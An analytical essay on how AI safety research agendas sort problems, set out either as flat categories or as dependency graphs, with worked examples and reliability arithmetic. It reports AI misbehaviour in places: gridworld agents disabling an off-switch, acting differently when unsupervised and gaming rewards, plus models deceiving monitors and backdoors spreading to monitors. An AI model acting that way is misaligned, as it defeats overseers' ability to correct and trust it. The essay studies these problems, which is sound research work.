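# Flat safety taxonomies and prerequisite graphs in AI safety research agendas

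## Research agendas, lists and dependency graphs

A research agenda is a document that names the problems a field should work on and explains why. AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, is a young field that already has many research agendas. In one such agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) observed that researchers recognised the importance of safety but that it was "often unclear what problems to prioritize or how to make progress".

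Research agendas address different readers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is for AI researchers of every level who already have some interest in humanity's long-term survival and want a technical place to begin. Funders both read and write agendas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, aims partly to inform research funding. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), by the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, sets out which questions are in scope for the year. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* answers outside researchers who ask what work an AI developer would find useful, and it includes problems the company wants solved but lacks the capacity to take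 on.

A newcomer mostly wants to know what there is to do and where their skills fit, and a list of problems is good enough for that. A funder with a fixed budget has to decide what to fund first, and a laboratory close to releasing a system has to know what must work before release. Both need to know how the problems depend on one another.

Ranking problems does not show which ones must be solved before others. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to score 105 research areas on importance and tractability, then multiplied the two scores to measure "promise", with a maximum of 25. The specialists rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years, including eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows. Each area has its own score, so a problem that blocks five others can rank below one that blocks none, unless the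 specialists counted the blocking as part of its importance.

### Three documents and two formats

Three agendas from 2018 to 2021 show the available formats. In the first post on the safety research blog of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini sorted technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, which Vika (2018) posted on the forum LessWrong on 27 September to announce the blog, quotes their modest claim that the three areas "cover a sufficiently wide spectrum to provide a useful categorisation".

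In ARCHES, dated 11 June 2020, Andrew Critch (University of California, Berkeley) and David Krueger (Université de Montréal) examined 29 research directions for their potential to reduce the risk of human extinction. They grouped the directions and drew arrows between the groups to show where progress in one should benefit another, but declined to argue for any particular priority among the directions.

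In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI presented four problems they considered ready for research: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

The 2018 and 2021 documents are flat taxonomies, which sort problems into categories without stating any order or dependence between them. A reader can check for flatness by rearranging the parts. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories as Ortega and Maini but orders them robustness, assurance, specification, and nothing is lost. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) previewed the four-part list without systemic safety, and the other three categories still made sense. Bengio and colleagues expanded their list from three areas in the previous edition, making societal resilience a fourth area in 2026.

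A dependency graph is a set of problems joined by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that B depends on A in some stated way. Anyone who removes a problem has to ask how that affects the problems that depend on it. Of the three documents, only ARCHES comes close to this format.

Some lists look like graphs because they follow a sequence. Bengio and colleagues arrange most of their material by the stages of an AI system's life, in which developers assess its risks, build it, and then control it after release. Research on control after release need not wait for research on how to build the system, so treating these stages as a research schedule would delay work that could start today.

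### Three kinds of arrow

An arrow in a dependency graph is of little use until its author says what "depends on" means, because the phrase can express claims of very different strength.

Problem A is a strict prerequisite of problem B if B cannot be solved while A is unsolved. Schmidt Sciences makes a claim of this form about misalignment, the gap between what a system reliably steers towards and what people intended. It says that before researchers can predict or prevent misalignment, they need sharper answers about what counts as misalignment and how much of it current systems show. A single team that prevented misalignment without those answers would refute this claim.

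A is a helpful input to B if progress on A makes B easier but B could be solved without it. Critch and Krueger mostly have this relation in mind when they expect work on one group of directions to "benefit but not subsume" work on the next. The claim that A is a helpful input to B is much harder to refute than the claim that A is a prerequisite. Even if somebody solves B while A is still open, progress on A might have made B quicker to solve.

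In a deployment dependency, a result on A must be in place before anyone deploys a solution to B, regardless of which is researched first. An example appears in the agenda published in May 2025 by the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The team wants training methods that keep a model honest when conditions change after release, and it expects these methods to fall short of perfect honesty. Researchers can still develop them, but where a single dishonest output could endanger safety or security, the team requires a robust way of handling the remaining failures before the model is deployed.

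Work on one problem can help research on a second, even when the result shouldn't be deployed until the second is solved. An engineer can build an engine before any brakes exist and learn from it how strong the brakes have to be, but nobody should drive the car until the brakes work. A graph that merges research and deployment arrows would seem to contradict itself, because the research arrow goes from engine to brakes and the deployment arrow goes the other way. Critch and Krueger separate research benefits from deployment benefits for much the same reason, since progress on an early problem can help later research and still do harm if people deploy the result too soon.

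### From arrows to a working order

Suppose that a team runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and that some of its answers are dangerous. The team faces four problems:

- Test: build a test that recognises and counts dangerous answers.
- Source: find the training data that leads to them.
- Monitor: catch them in live conversations.
- Repair: retrain the chatbot so that it stops giving them.

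If the four problems form a flat list, the team can work on them in 24 orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Four strict prerequisites rule out some of these orders. Test must come before both Source and Monitor because the team can't trace or catch dangerous answers until it can recognise them. Repair must come after Source because the retraining has to leave out the bad data, and after Monitor because it also has to use fresh mistakes from live conversations as examples.

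A team can find a working order by repeatedly choosing a problem with no incoming arrow, placing it next in the order, and removing it along with its outgoing arrows. Only Test starts with no incoming arrow, so it comes first. Removing it leaves Source and Monitor with no incoming arrows, so they can follow in either order, and Repair comes last. This leaves two of the 24 possible orders. A team with enough people can work on Source and Monitor at the same time and finish in three rounds instead of four. Nothing in the graph favors Source over Monitor, so a team that can work on only one at a time has to choose on other grounds, such as cost.

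A cycle is a chain of arrows that returns to where it began, so no problem in it can come first. Suppose another strict arrow, Monitor → Test, is added on the grounds that nobody can write a realistic test without examples from live conversations. Test and Monitor must now each come after the other. Every problem has an incoming arrow, so the procedure stops before placing any of them. Source and Repair are outside the cycle, but they can't be placed either because they must come after it.

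Loops are common in real research. UK AISI describes theory, experiment and engineering as parts of the alignment problem that inform one another. For instance, a theoretical method is of no use without an efficient implementation, and experiments have to validate the theory. If the arrows in a loop mark helpful inputs, researchers can still start work, moving from a rough test to a weak monitor to a better test. If the arrows mark strict prerequisites, either the plan fails or the problems are defined too broadly. In the chatbot example, splitting Test in two restores a working order, Rough test → Monitor → Realistic test.

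Two arrows into the same problem can also mean either that both prerequisites are needed or that one is enough. Repair, as described, needs both Source and Monitor. Suppose instead that either would do, because the team could remove the bad data or leave it alone and train against the mistakes that the monitor catches. The drawing would be the same, but the team could go from Test to Source to Repair and never build the monitor. A dead end in Source, which blocks Repair when both are needed, would then block it only if Monitor also reached a dead end.

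There is also no single convention for reading the arrows in such a graph. The procedure for finding a working order treats every arrow as an "and", since it places a problem only after everything that points to it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), a paper about AI systems that combine several capabilities, starts from the opposite convention, in which each arrow stands for something sufficient by itself. An ordinary graph read this way cannot show that a system must understand the user's intent, understand the user's context and have access to a database, all three together, before it can generate an answer. The remedy is either an artificial node that stands for the combination or a hypergraph, in which one arrow can start from several nodes.

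Both patterns turn up in agendas. UK AISI's plan for debate, a training game meant to reward honest and accurate answers, rests on four claims, and a developer has to defend all of them:

- that training taught the systems to play the game well;
- that the game rewards correctness;
- that behaviour will stay similar after release;
- that correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

Anthropic, by contrast, describes alternative grounds for confidence that a system will not cause a catastrophe. The system may lack the necessary capabilities, or developers may surround it with safeguards it could not defeat. It may also be sufficiently aligned, but developers would then need evaluations good enough to establish this. An agenda that listed capability testing, safeguards, alignment and alignment evaluation side by side would not show which of these are alternatives and which are needed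 together.

### Possible arrows and missing ones

Turning a list into a graph means considering every ordered pair of problems. A list of *n* problems has *n*(*n* − 1) possible arrows, which is 6 for the three categories of 2018, 12 for the four of 2021, 812 for the 29 directions in ARCHES, and 10,920 for the 105 areas in *Expert Survey*. A graph without cycles can hold at most half of them (406 for ARCHES), because two problems cannot each come before the other, but its author does not know in advance which half. At ten minutes a pair, the 812 judgements for ARCHES would take about 135 hours. Critch and Krueger called the task "daunting" and grouped their directions partly to reduce the number of links to consider. These totals do not include judgements about which arrows combine by "and" and which by "or".

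Few authors will check every pair at that scale, so the absence of an arrow is ambiguous. It can mean that the two problems are independent, that nobody knows whether they are, or that the author never considered the pair.

Authors sometimes state outright that questions are independent. UK AISI says that most of the open questions from its work on debate "do not depend on progress on other questions", so a researcher can start on any of those. The same team is far less confident about alignment research more broadly, and calls the interdependencies between areas "often hard to spot and not completely understood". Two areas with no arrow between them may therefore still be dependent, and a funder who backs only one takes a risk.

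The most common gaps are probably those that reflect only where authors have spent their time. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, written for grant applicants, follows academic disciplines and invites readers to jump to their own speciality. Some subfields have much more detail than others, but the institute warns against reading this as a sign of importance, since much of the variation reflects where its staff and collaborators have focused so far. Anthropic asked members of its alignment team to describe problems they thought important and then sorted the results into broad categories, which did not require anyone to compare one problem with another. The company calls the result a "tasting menu", and Schmidt Sciences says its own questions are "not exhaustive". Such lists may omit a dependency because they omit one of the problems it connects.

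The 2021 list is an awkward case because Hendrycks and colleagues draw no arrows between their four problems but call them "interconnected and interdependent" in their conclusion. A missing arrow therefore can't generally mean that two problems are independent, and readers have to work out from the text which of the twelve possible arrows they had in mind.

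## Finding the order inside DeepMind's 2018 categories

The three categories in DeepMind's 2018 list allow only six possible prerequisite arrows, few enough to check one at a time. Ortega and Maini draw none of them in their post, *Building safe artificial intelligence*, so any order has to be inferred from what the categories mean.

Specification problems are gaps between what people want from an AI system and what it does. In the post, the "ideal specification" describes a system fully aligned with its operator's wishes, and the "revealed specification" is the one the system's behaviour actually follows. Between them is the design specification. Developers can't give a system their wishes directly, so they give it an objective, such as a reward function, which awards points for certain outcomes.

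*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), which uses the same three categories, gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner whose designers want a clean floor but reward it for collecting dirt. It might learn to puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever. Such gaps are older than AI, and Alexander (2018) pointed out in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, that they are not restricted to machine learning, or even to software.

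A robust system stays within safe limits when something disturbs it. The disturbance may be an adversarial input, crafted to cause a mistake, or a distributional shift, where conditions differ from those in training. The vacuum cleaner has a robustness problem if it breaks the first vase it encounters. The post's robustness category covers preventing such failures, recovering from them, and safe exploration, which means avoiding harm while learning.

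Assurance lets people understand and control a system while it operates. It consists of monitoring, such as using interpretability methods to show how the system reaches its outputs, and enforcement, such as interrupting the system. Specification and robustness are properties people want a system to have, whereas assurance also protects people when a system lacks those properties.

### The two-way split of 2017

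A year earlier, DeepMind researchers including Ortega had used only two categories, robustness and specification, in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017). The paper presents a set of small grid worlds, none larger than ten cells by ten, in which a learning agent moves one cell at a time. Each world has a reward function, which the agent observes and learns to maximise, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers want. A problem is one of robustness if the two functions are identical and one of specification if they differ.

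In the off-switch world, an agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The direct route passes through a cell that stops the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends at 100 steps. A longer route passes over a button that disables the interruption. Suppose the direct route takes *d* steps and the longer one takes *b*:

- On the direct route, the agent earns 50 − *d* half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −25 − *d*/2.
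- On the button route, it always earns 50 − *b*.

The agent earns more reward by taking the longer route to press the button whenever that route takes 75 steps or fewer. The performance function matches the reward function only on episodes without an interruption, where the direct route scores higher because it is shorter. The two functions rank the routes in opposite orders, so the off-switch problem counts as a specification problem.

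In the lava world, the reward function and the performance function are identical, and both give points for reaching the goal without falling into lava. But the bridge over the lava shifts by one cell after training. Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. In the altered world the agents averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points, and some ran straight at the lava. They failed even though the reward function was right, which makes this a robustness problem.

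The 2017 rule sorts problems into two categories, and the 2018 post added a third, assurance. Leike and colleagues had left interpretability out of the 2017 paper because they found it hard to express as a gridworld, and the 2018 post put it under assurance. The post also moved interruption there from specification.

The 2017 paper suggests a ranking of specification and robustness problems, but doesn't show that solving one depends on solving the other. An agent that becomes more robust will probably earn more reward, so it has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, whereas a faulty reward function gives it no incentive to correct the fault. Leike and colleagues inferred that specification should probably have higher priority in safety research. One of their own results limits this argument, because an incentive to improve doesn't help much when the first mistake is a disaster. In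 a world where an agent had to cross an island without touching the water, both algorithms eventually succeeded, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times.

### Testing the six arrows

The way to test an arrow from A to B is to ask whether anyone could declare B solved while A remained unsolved. One believable case shows that A is not a strict prerequisite. The word "declare" matters because people may solve a problem without being able to show that they have. If they need A only to show that B is solved, the arrow is a deployment dependency. Each verdict below is an inference from the post's definitions and other work.

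The arrow from specification to robustness looks strict at first, since behaviour can be robust only relative to some standard. In another gridworld, the reward sets the wrong standard. An agent in a boat race earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise and loses 1 point per step. It can gain 1 point every two steps by moving back and forth over one tile. Over a 100-step episode this earns 50 points, as much as racing would, without completing a lap. Making this agent more robust would only make it move back and forth more reliably. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act with some independence, describes robustness as "often necessary but not sufficient for safety".

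Robustness research can start with much less than a full specification, however. In the interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Kohli, who led DeepMind's team on safe and robust AI, described how a slight change to a picture can make a neural network mistake a school bus for an ostrich. Researchers can measure progress on this failure with a single rule, that small changes should not alter the label. They do not need a complete account of what people want from image recognition, which Kohli said training examples can give only in part.

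*The Missing Layer* (2026), a paper on the oversight of AI systems, puts specification and robustness on different axes of a grid. The cell where they meet requires "safe operating envelopes", the limits within which a system must stay. On this view, robustness needs its own piece of specification. A strict arrow therefore runs from the specification of the property at stake to the robustness problem, but not from the specification category as a whole.

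Robustness is a prerequisite for specification only if solving specification means making the revealed specification match the ideal one. Making the design match the ideal does not require robustness, because the lava world's reward function stays correct even when agents run into the lava. If the revealed specification must match, every robustness failure is also a specification failure, so robustness is a prerequisite by definition. The post's contrast between ideal and revealed specifications suggests this definition, but it would make robustness a part of specification instead of a separate category. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* has the same difficulty, since it defines specification problems by the behaviour that is "revealed empirically" but classifies the broken vase as a robustness problem.

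Even on the first reading, one way of solving specification requires robustness. Leike and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to write an error-free reward function for any reasonably complex real-world task, and suggest training a predictor of what people would reward. The predictor has to generalise to situations that nobody has judged, which is a robustness problem. If the arrows connected whole categories, this one and the one from specification to robustness would form a cycle. Separating the predictor's robustness from the agent's removes the cycle, because a team can make the predictor reliable first and then use it to train the agent.

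Assurance also depends on specification, because monitoring needs a standard to check against. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches that combine three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof certificate. Without the specification, the verifier would have nothing to prove. *The Missing Layer* claims more broadly that a specification failure "cascades into every other layer's ability to do its job". Specification is a strict prerequisite for any monitor meant to detect unacceptable behaviour, although again the monitor needs a particular specification, not the whole category.

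Enforcement depends less on specification. Somebody who sees a robot about to hit a child can press a stop button without a written specification, provided that the button still works. In the off-switch gridworld, the faulty reward function gives the agent a reason to disable the interruption, and A2C learned to press the button that does this. Rainbow had the same reward function but was indifferent to interruptions. It is an off-policy algorithm, so it can learn the value of one way of acting while following another, and interruptions need not distort what it learns. The result required a small code change so that Rainbow learned from the action the interruption forced on it rather than the one it had proposed. One gridworld is weak evidence, but enforcement worked with Rainbow despite the faulty reward, so specification is not a strict prerequisite for enforcement.

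Work on specification can still help enforcement. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares penalties that discourage an agent from disturbing its surroundings. Some penalize only reductions in what the agent could go on to achieve, while others also penalize increases. Penalizing increases would also discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, because it could achieve more if nobody could stop it.

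The two arrows out of assurance concern evidence. A reward function can be right before anyone has checked it, and a system can be robust before anyone has proved it, but it is harder to declare either problem solved without that evidence. Leike and colleagues warned that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists. In one of their test environments, an agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only if a supervisor is present. Both algorithms they tested learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent, so an evaluator who saw only the supervised episodes would have found nothing wrong.

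The same difficulty arises with robustness. Kohli's team looked for efficient ways to find a system's worst failures instead of relying on random tests. It also worked on formal verification, which aims to prove mathematically that a system stays within certain bounds, whereas sampling can show only that it usually does. Assurance is therefore a deployment dependency for both specification and robustness. Researchers can make progress on either without it, but they can't tell when the work is good enough to use.

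The remaining arrow runs from robustness to assurance. A monitor can work on a system that is not robust, which is when people need it most. But many monitors are themselves learned models, and an input that causes errors in the system may also cause errors in its monitor. Learned monitors therefore need to be robust themselves, unlike a switch that cuts the power.

The six verdicts don't order the three categories as wholes, but they do order smaller problems. A team first specifies a property it wants to protect. It can then train the system to respect that property and build a monitor for it at the same time. Next, the team does testing and verification, and it may return to correct the specification based on the results. It deploys the system only once the checks are good enough.

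Bengio and colleagues use a similar sequence from safety engineering: specify and validate the desired behaviour, design a system that meets the specification, and verify that it does. Robustness appears in two of these steps, as resistance to tampering in design and as robustness testing in verification. Making a system robust and showing that it is robust are separate problems with different prerequisites, but a single "robustness" category does not distinguish them.

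### How useful the categories were

Ortega and Maini offered their categories as a useful way to organise "ongoing and future research", without claiming any order among them, and said that their views would inevitably evolve. The best evidence on whether the categories are useful comes from a literature review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which searched for AI safety research up to November 2023 and narrowed 2,783 candidate papers to 383. Building on DeepMind's categories, the review sorted the risks that these papers address into eight types. Lack of monitoring and lack of control enforcement correspond to the two parts of assurance. Adversarial attacks, unsafe exploration, changing conditions, and noise and outliers fit under robustness, while misspecification and undesirable behaviour fit most naturally under specification.

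The scheme was therefore broad enough to organise five years of later work, most of it by people outside DeepMind's safety team. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started from the scheme, so their review is not an independent test of it. The review's counts also don't show where the field's effort went. Noise and outliers formed the largest group, but the three safety terms in the database search included "robust" and no term for assurance.

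The categories are less reliable for sorting each piece of work into a single place. Krakovna and colleagues noted that researchers had mostly studied side effects as a safe exploration problem, which belongs to robustness, but that side effects can also occur after training if the reward function fails to penalise them, which is a specification problem. Learning from human feedback has also been placed in different categories. Leike and colleagues discussed it as a remedy for specification problems, whereas Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list a well-known paper on training language models with human feedback under lack of control enforcement. A funder who counted grants by category could get different totals from the same projects, depending on how they were classified.

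Assurance also became narrower as others adopted the scheme. CSET defines it as establishing that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system, which leaves out enforcement. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) takes its categories from CSET, treats assurance as analogous to interpretability, and judges the three categories important but "not sufficient" for teams of people and AI systems in aerospace. Assurance in this narrower sense depends less on specification, because researchers can study how a network works without first deciding what it ought to do.

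Krakovna later divided the field in a way that states a dependence, which the three categories of 2018 did not. The abstract of a talk listed by the University of Maryland separates work on the components of an aligned system, such as reward design and generalisation, from work that makes progress on those components more effective, such as interpretability and theory. Reward design and generalisation roughly match specification and robustness, and interpretability and theory help with both.

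## Finding the order inside the 2021 list of unsolved problems

The 2021 list gives readers more to work with than DeepMind's three categories, because Hendrycks and colleagues break their four categories into twelve smaller problems and often mention one while discussing another:

- Robustness has two problems: withstanding Black Swans, which are rare and extreme events that nobody planned for, and withstanding adversaries.
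- Monitoring has three: detecting anomalies, getting models to convey accurately what they know and how sure they are, and finding hidden functions. These include backdoors planted by an attacker and abilities that nobody expected.
- Alignment has five: learning human values, turning that knowledge into action, preventing proxy gaming (exploiting flaws in a measure that stands in for what people want), clarifying values as ethical views change, and avoiding unintended consequences.
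- Systemic safety has two: using machine learning to defend computer systems, and using it to help leaders forecast events and make decisions.

Hendrycks and colleagues call all four categories "ready for research", and each contains something that researchers could start on in 2021, but not every problem was ready. Their appendix gives each of the twelve problems one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Anomaly detection, turning values into action, and cybersecurity get three dots for tractability, which means that a large research effort would pay off and easy gains remain. Value clarification and unintended consequences get only one, which means that large efforts would probably achieve little for now, perhaps because researchers lack the right concepts or because the work needs far more advanced AI. Both problems therefore seem to have a prerequisite that isn't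 on the list.

### From external to systemic safety

Hendrycks and colleagues first called the fourth category "External Safety" and renamed it "Systemic Safety" in a later version. The category kept the same two problems, and much of the rewording is slight. For example, the "external context" in which AI systems operate became the "larger context".

The new name suggests a different place in a dependency graph, however. Something external stands outside the AI system, like a fence around a building, and can count as one layer of protection among four. Something systemic can affect the other layers too. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, took the second view when they matched the four categories to a formula:

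Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

In AI, alignment reduces the hazard, as safer chemicals do in a chemical plant. Monitoring reduces exposure, as a remote site does, and robustness reduces vulnerability, as protective clothing does. Systemic safety reduces hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika say that the multiplication sign in the formula "merely indicates interaction", so the formula doesn't establish that the factors can change separately. If it meant ordinary multiplication, the formula would support a flat list, because halving any one factor would halve the risk whatever happened to the other two, and halving all three in any order would leave an eighth of it. But the role they give systemic safety suggests that the factors sometimes change together. Under ordinary multiplication, a bad government decision that raised each factor by half would more than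 triple the risk (1.5³ ≈ 3.4).

The description of alignment also changed. Both versions' abstracts describe it as "steering ML systems", but a footnote describes it as making systems "avoid creating hazards" in the earlier version and "inherently less hazardous" in the later one. Hendrycks and Mazeika likewise describe alignment as reducing "inherent model hazards", such as dishonesty and power-seeking.

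This affects the order of the research. Steering a system seems to require learning human values first, to know where to steer it, but making a system less hazardous requires only some agreement on what it should avoid. For example, a team can train a model not to lie without first working out what makes a human life go well.

### The case for a flat list

The best argument for leaving the list flat is that the categories are layers of protection. In the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate their four categories this way, though they call the drawing "highly simplified".

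A table in their appendix supports the picture. It covers five kinds of hazard:

- known unknowns;
- unknown unknowns;
- hazards that emerge as systems grow;
- rare extreme events;
- adversaries and deception.

For each kind of hazard, every category includes at least one problem on which progress would reduce vulnerability or exposure. Progress on all twelve problems would therefore provide four layers of protection against each kind, one from each category.

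Teams can build separate layers at the same time, and Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons not to wait. They cite an estimate from a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. They also argue that safety methods, like some mathematical proofs, need years of scrutiny. A published proof of the four-colour theorem went unchallenged for years before somebody found the flaw. A team that waits for someone else to solve a prerequisite loses some of the time for that scrutiny.

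A mediocre safety layer can still be useful if it catches hazards that the other layers miss. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), a paper on judging AI agents as part of a wider safety system, gives the example of a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). If the assistant catches nothing that the researcher missed, 20% of hazards still go unnoticed.

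Research problems can have an order even when the causes of accidents do not. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes, including feedback loops, so it is a mistake to demand that every researcher trace a direct line from their work to a particular failure. This objection could also be raised against dependency graphs, but a graph of research problems shows which results other results need, not what causes accidents. For example, engineers may need a working smoke detector before they can test an automatic sprinkler, however many things combine to start a fire.

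### When the layers share a weakness

Suppose that each of the four layers fails one time in ten, and that the failures are independent. All four then fail together one time in 10,000:

(1/10)⁴ = 1/10,000

Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% reliability is one nine and 99.99% is four. Nines add up across independent layers when any one layer is enough to prevent harm. Four layers with one nine each give four nines, and adding a nine to any of them raises the total by one. Under these assumptions, a funder has no reason to prioritize one category over another unless progress in one costs less.

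Now suppose that all four layers rest on one shared prerequisite, which fails one time in twenty and takes every layer down with it. The rest of the time, the layers fail independently as before. The chance that nothing stops the hazard is

1/20 + (19/20 × 1/10,000) ≈ 0.0501

or about one in twenty. This is roughly 500 times the earlier figure, and the four nines have shrunk to 1.3. The numbers are only illustrative, but engineers know the pattern well. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, adds a similar term for a common cause that defeats two barriers at once. When the barriers are otherwise reliable, even a small common cause can account for most of the remaining risk.

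The shared prerequisite also changes where effort should go. If all four layers improved tenfold, so that each failed one time in 100, the total failure rate would still be about one in 20. Halving the prerequisite's failure rate to one in 40 would roughly halve the total.

Testing one layer at a time would not expose the problem. Suppose the one-in-ten failure rate measured for each layer already includes the shared failures. Each layer would then fail only about 5% of the time when the prerequisite held, but all four would still fail together about one time in twenty. Four separate measurements of one in ten are therefore compatible with a combined rate of one in 10,000, one in twenty, or even one in ten, if the layers always fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) likewise points out that if every alignment technique had exactly the same failure modes, using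 several would add no protection.

Somebody therefore has to check whether the layers are independent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", but describing layers as independent doesn't guarantee that they are. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, criticises the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failure is random. That assumption is especially doubtful when an adversary is looking for a way through every layer.

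Software experiments suggest that failures often coincide even without an adversary. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that people had written independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and again found substantial overlap in the failures. In a larger study of twelve models and 224 programming problems, Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs by majority vote and got less than half of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given.

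These experiments involve several attempts at the same task. Robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety are different tasks, so their failures may overlap less. But developers may use similar models for all four, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also reports research in which more capable models made more correlated errors.

The layers argument has another difficulty, even if all failures are independent. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that safety "requires research on all four problems, not just one", because a system with the right objectives may still go wrong in a rare event, or attackers may compromise the software it runs on. In these cases, success in one category does not make up for failure in another. If safety needed all four categories to work, and each failed independently one time in ten, the chance of at least one failure would be about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴).

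With the same individual failure rates, the four categories have a combined failure rate of one in 10,000 if they are alternatives, or about one in three if all four are required. Which case applies probably varies by hazard. A monitor may catch a misaligned system before it does damage, but it offers little protection if an attacker controls the computer it runs on.

### The arrows in the text

The paper's cross-references show where the categories depend on one another. The table sorts these links into strict prerequisites, helpful inputs and deployment dependencies. The classifications are inferences from the paper's wording and the reasons it gives.

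| Arrow | Passage in the paper | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness → alignment | Learned proxies "must become more adversarially robust" to resist gaming | Strict prerequisite, for learned proxies under strong pressure |
| Robustness → monitoring and systemic safety | Neural networks that detect intruders or malware fail if adversaries can bypass them | Strict prerequisite, for learned detectors that face adversaries |
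| Monitoring → alignment | Anomaly detectors and honest outputs can help expose proxy gaming, and inspection can reveal unintended goals | Helpful input |
| Monitoring → robustness | Researchers could detect adversarial anomalies, and detectors can trigger fail-safes in unexpected events | Helpful input |
| Monitoring → systemic safety | Anomaly detection helps to find suspicious activity on computer networks | Helpful input |
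| Alignment → monitoring | Agents that seek human approval may learn to deceive people and hide this from monitors | Helpful input, by implication |
| Systemic safety → the other three | Some systems "need to operate on computers that are secure", and reliable systems are not safe in the hands of institutions that decide badly | Deployment dependency |

These passages account for ten of the twelve possible arrows between the categories. The missing two run from alignment to robustness and from alignment to systemic safety. Alignment comes closest to being last in the order, because the other three categories all help it and the passages don't explicitly describe it helping any of them.

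The wording differs most clearly in the discussion of proxy gaming, where Hendrycks and colleagues say that learned proxies "must" become more robust but that progress in monitoring "can help". Hendrycks was equally firm about robustness in his earlier preview of the paper, writing that "we cannot just learn a proxy for human values". An optimiser, such as an agent that seeks the highest possible score, will search for errors in the proxy, much as an attacker searches for inputs that fool an image classifier.

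However strongly the dependence is worded, the test applied to DeepMind's categories makes robustness a strict prerequisite only if nobody could prevent proxy gaming while the proxy remained fragile. But Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, under unintended consequences, that agents could obey constraints, act cautiously and prefer reversible actions. Such an agent might not optimise a flawed proxy hard enough to exploit it. Robustness is a strict prerequisite where a powerful optimiser pursues a learned proxy without such limits. Even then, the proxy needs to withstand only that optimiser, which is a narrower problem than adversarial robustness in general.

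There is also some order within the categories. Turning values into action requires some knowledge of them, so value learning comes first. Within monitoring, developers have to find a hazardous ability before they can deliberately remove it, and then look again in case it is only hidden. The two robustness problems form a cycle, but a harmless one, because each helps with the other and neither has to come first. Training against worst-case adversaries may prepare a system for rare events, and preparation for rare events could help when an adversary causes one or strikes during one.

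Monitoring and alignment form another such cycle. Better monitoring helps expose misaligned behaviour, and better alignment reduces a system's incentive to deceive the monitor. The cycle matters more at deployment, because a developer may want a trustworthy monitor to confirm that the system is aligned, but may also want the system to be aligned so that they can be confident it isn't deceiving the monitor. A separate monitor would make monitoring and alignment less dependent on each other, provided that it did not share the monitored system's faults.

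### A shared prerequisite on the list

Adversarial robustness is the problem on the list that most resembles the shared prerequisite in the calculation. Learned proxies, learned monitors and learned cyber defences all need it, though they fall into three different categories. If neural networks remain easy to fool, all three are weaker than they appear on the list.

The match with the calculation is imperfect because fooling a neural network does not disable an ordinary software patch, and an input that fools one network may not fool another. The layers are more likely to fail together if they have a common origin. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers increasingly derive their models from a single upstream model, so one compromised model could spread backdoors to many others. A monitor derived from the same upstream model as the system it watches might share that system's backdoor.

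*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends giving barriers different technologies, signal paths or power sources to make them less vulnerable to a common cause. The equivalent for AI would be a monitor from a different model family, or a check that uses no learned model. The programming results suggest that changing the model only partly solves the problem, since programs from different models still failed on the same tests.

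Research can mostly start in parallel despite the strict arrows. A team can study human values, build anomaly detectors or improve forecasting while neural networks are still easy to fool. The arrows matter more for judging whether the work is finished. For example, a learned measure of human wellbeing may perform well in ordinary tests and still be unfit for a powerful agent to maximise.

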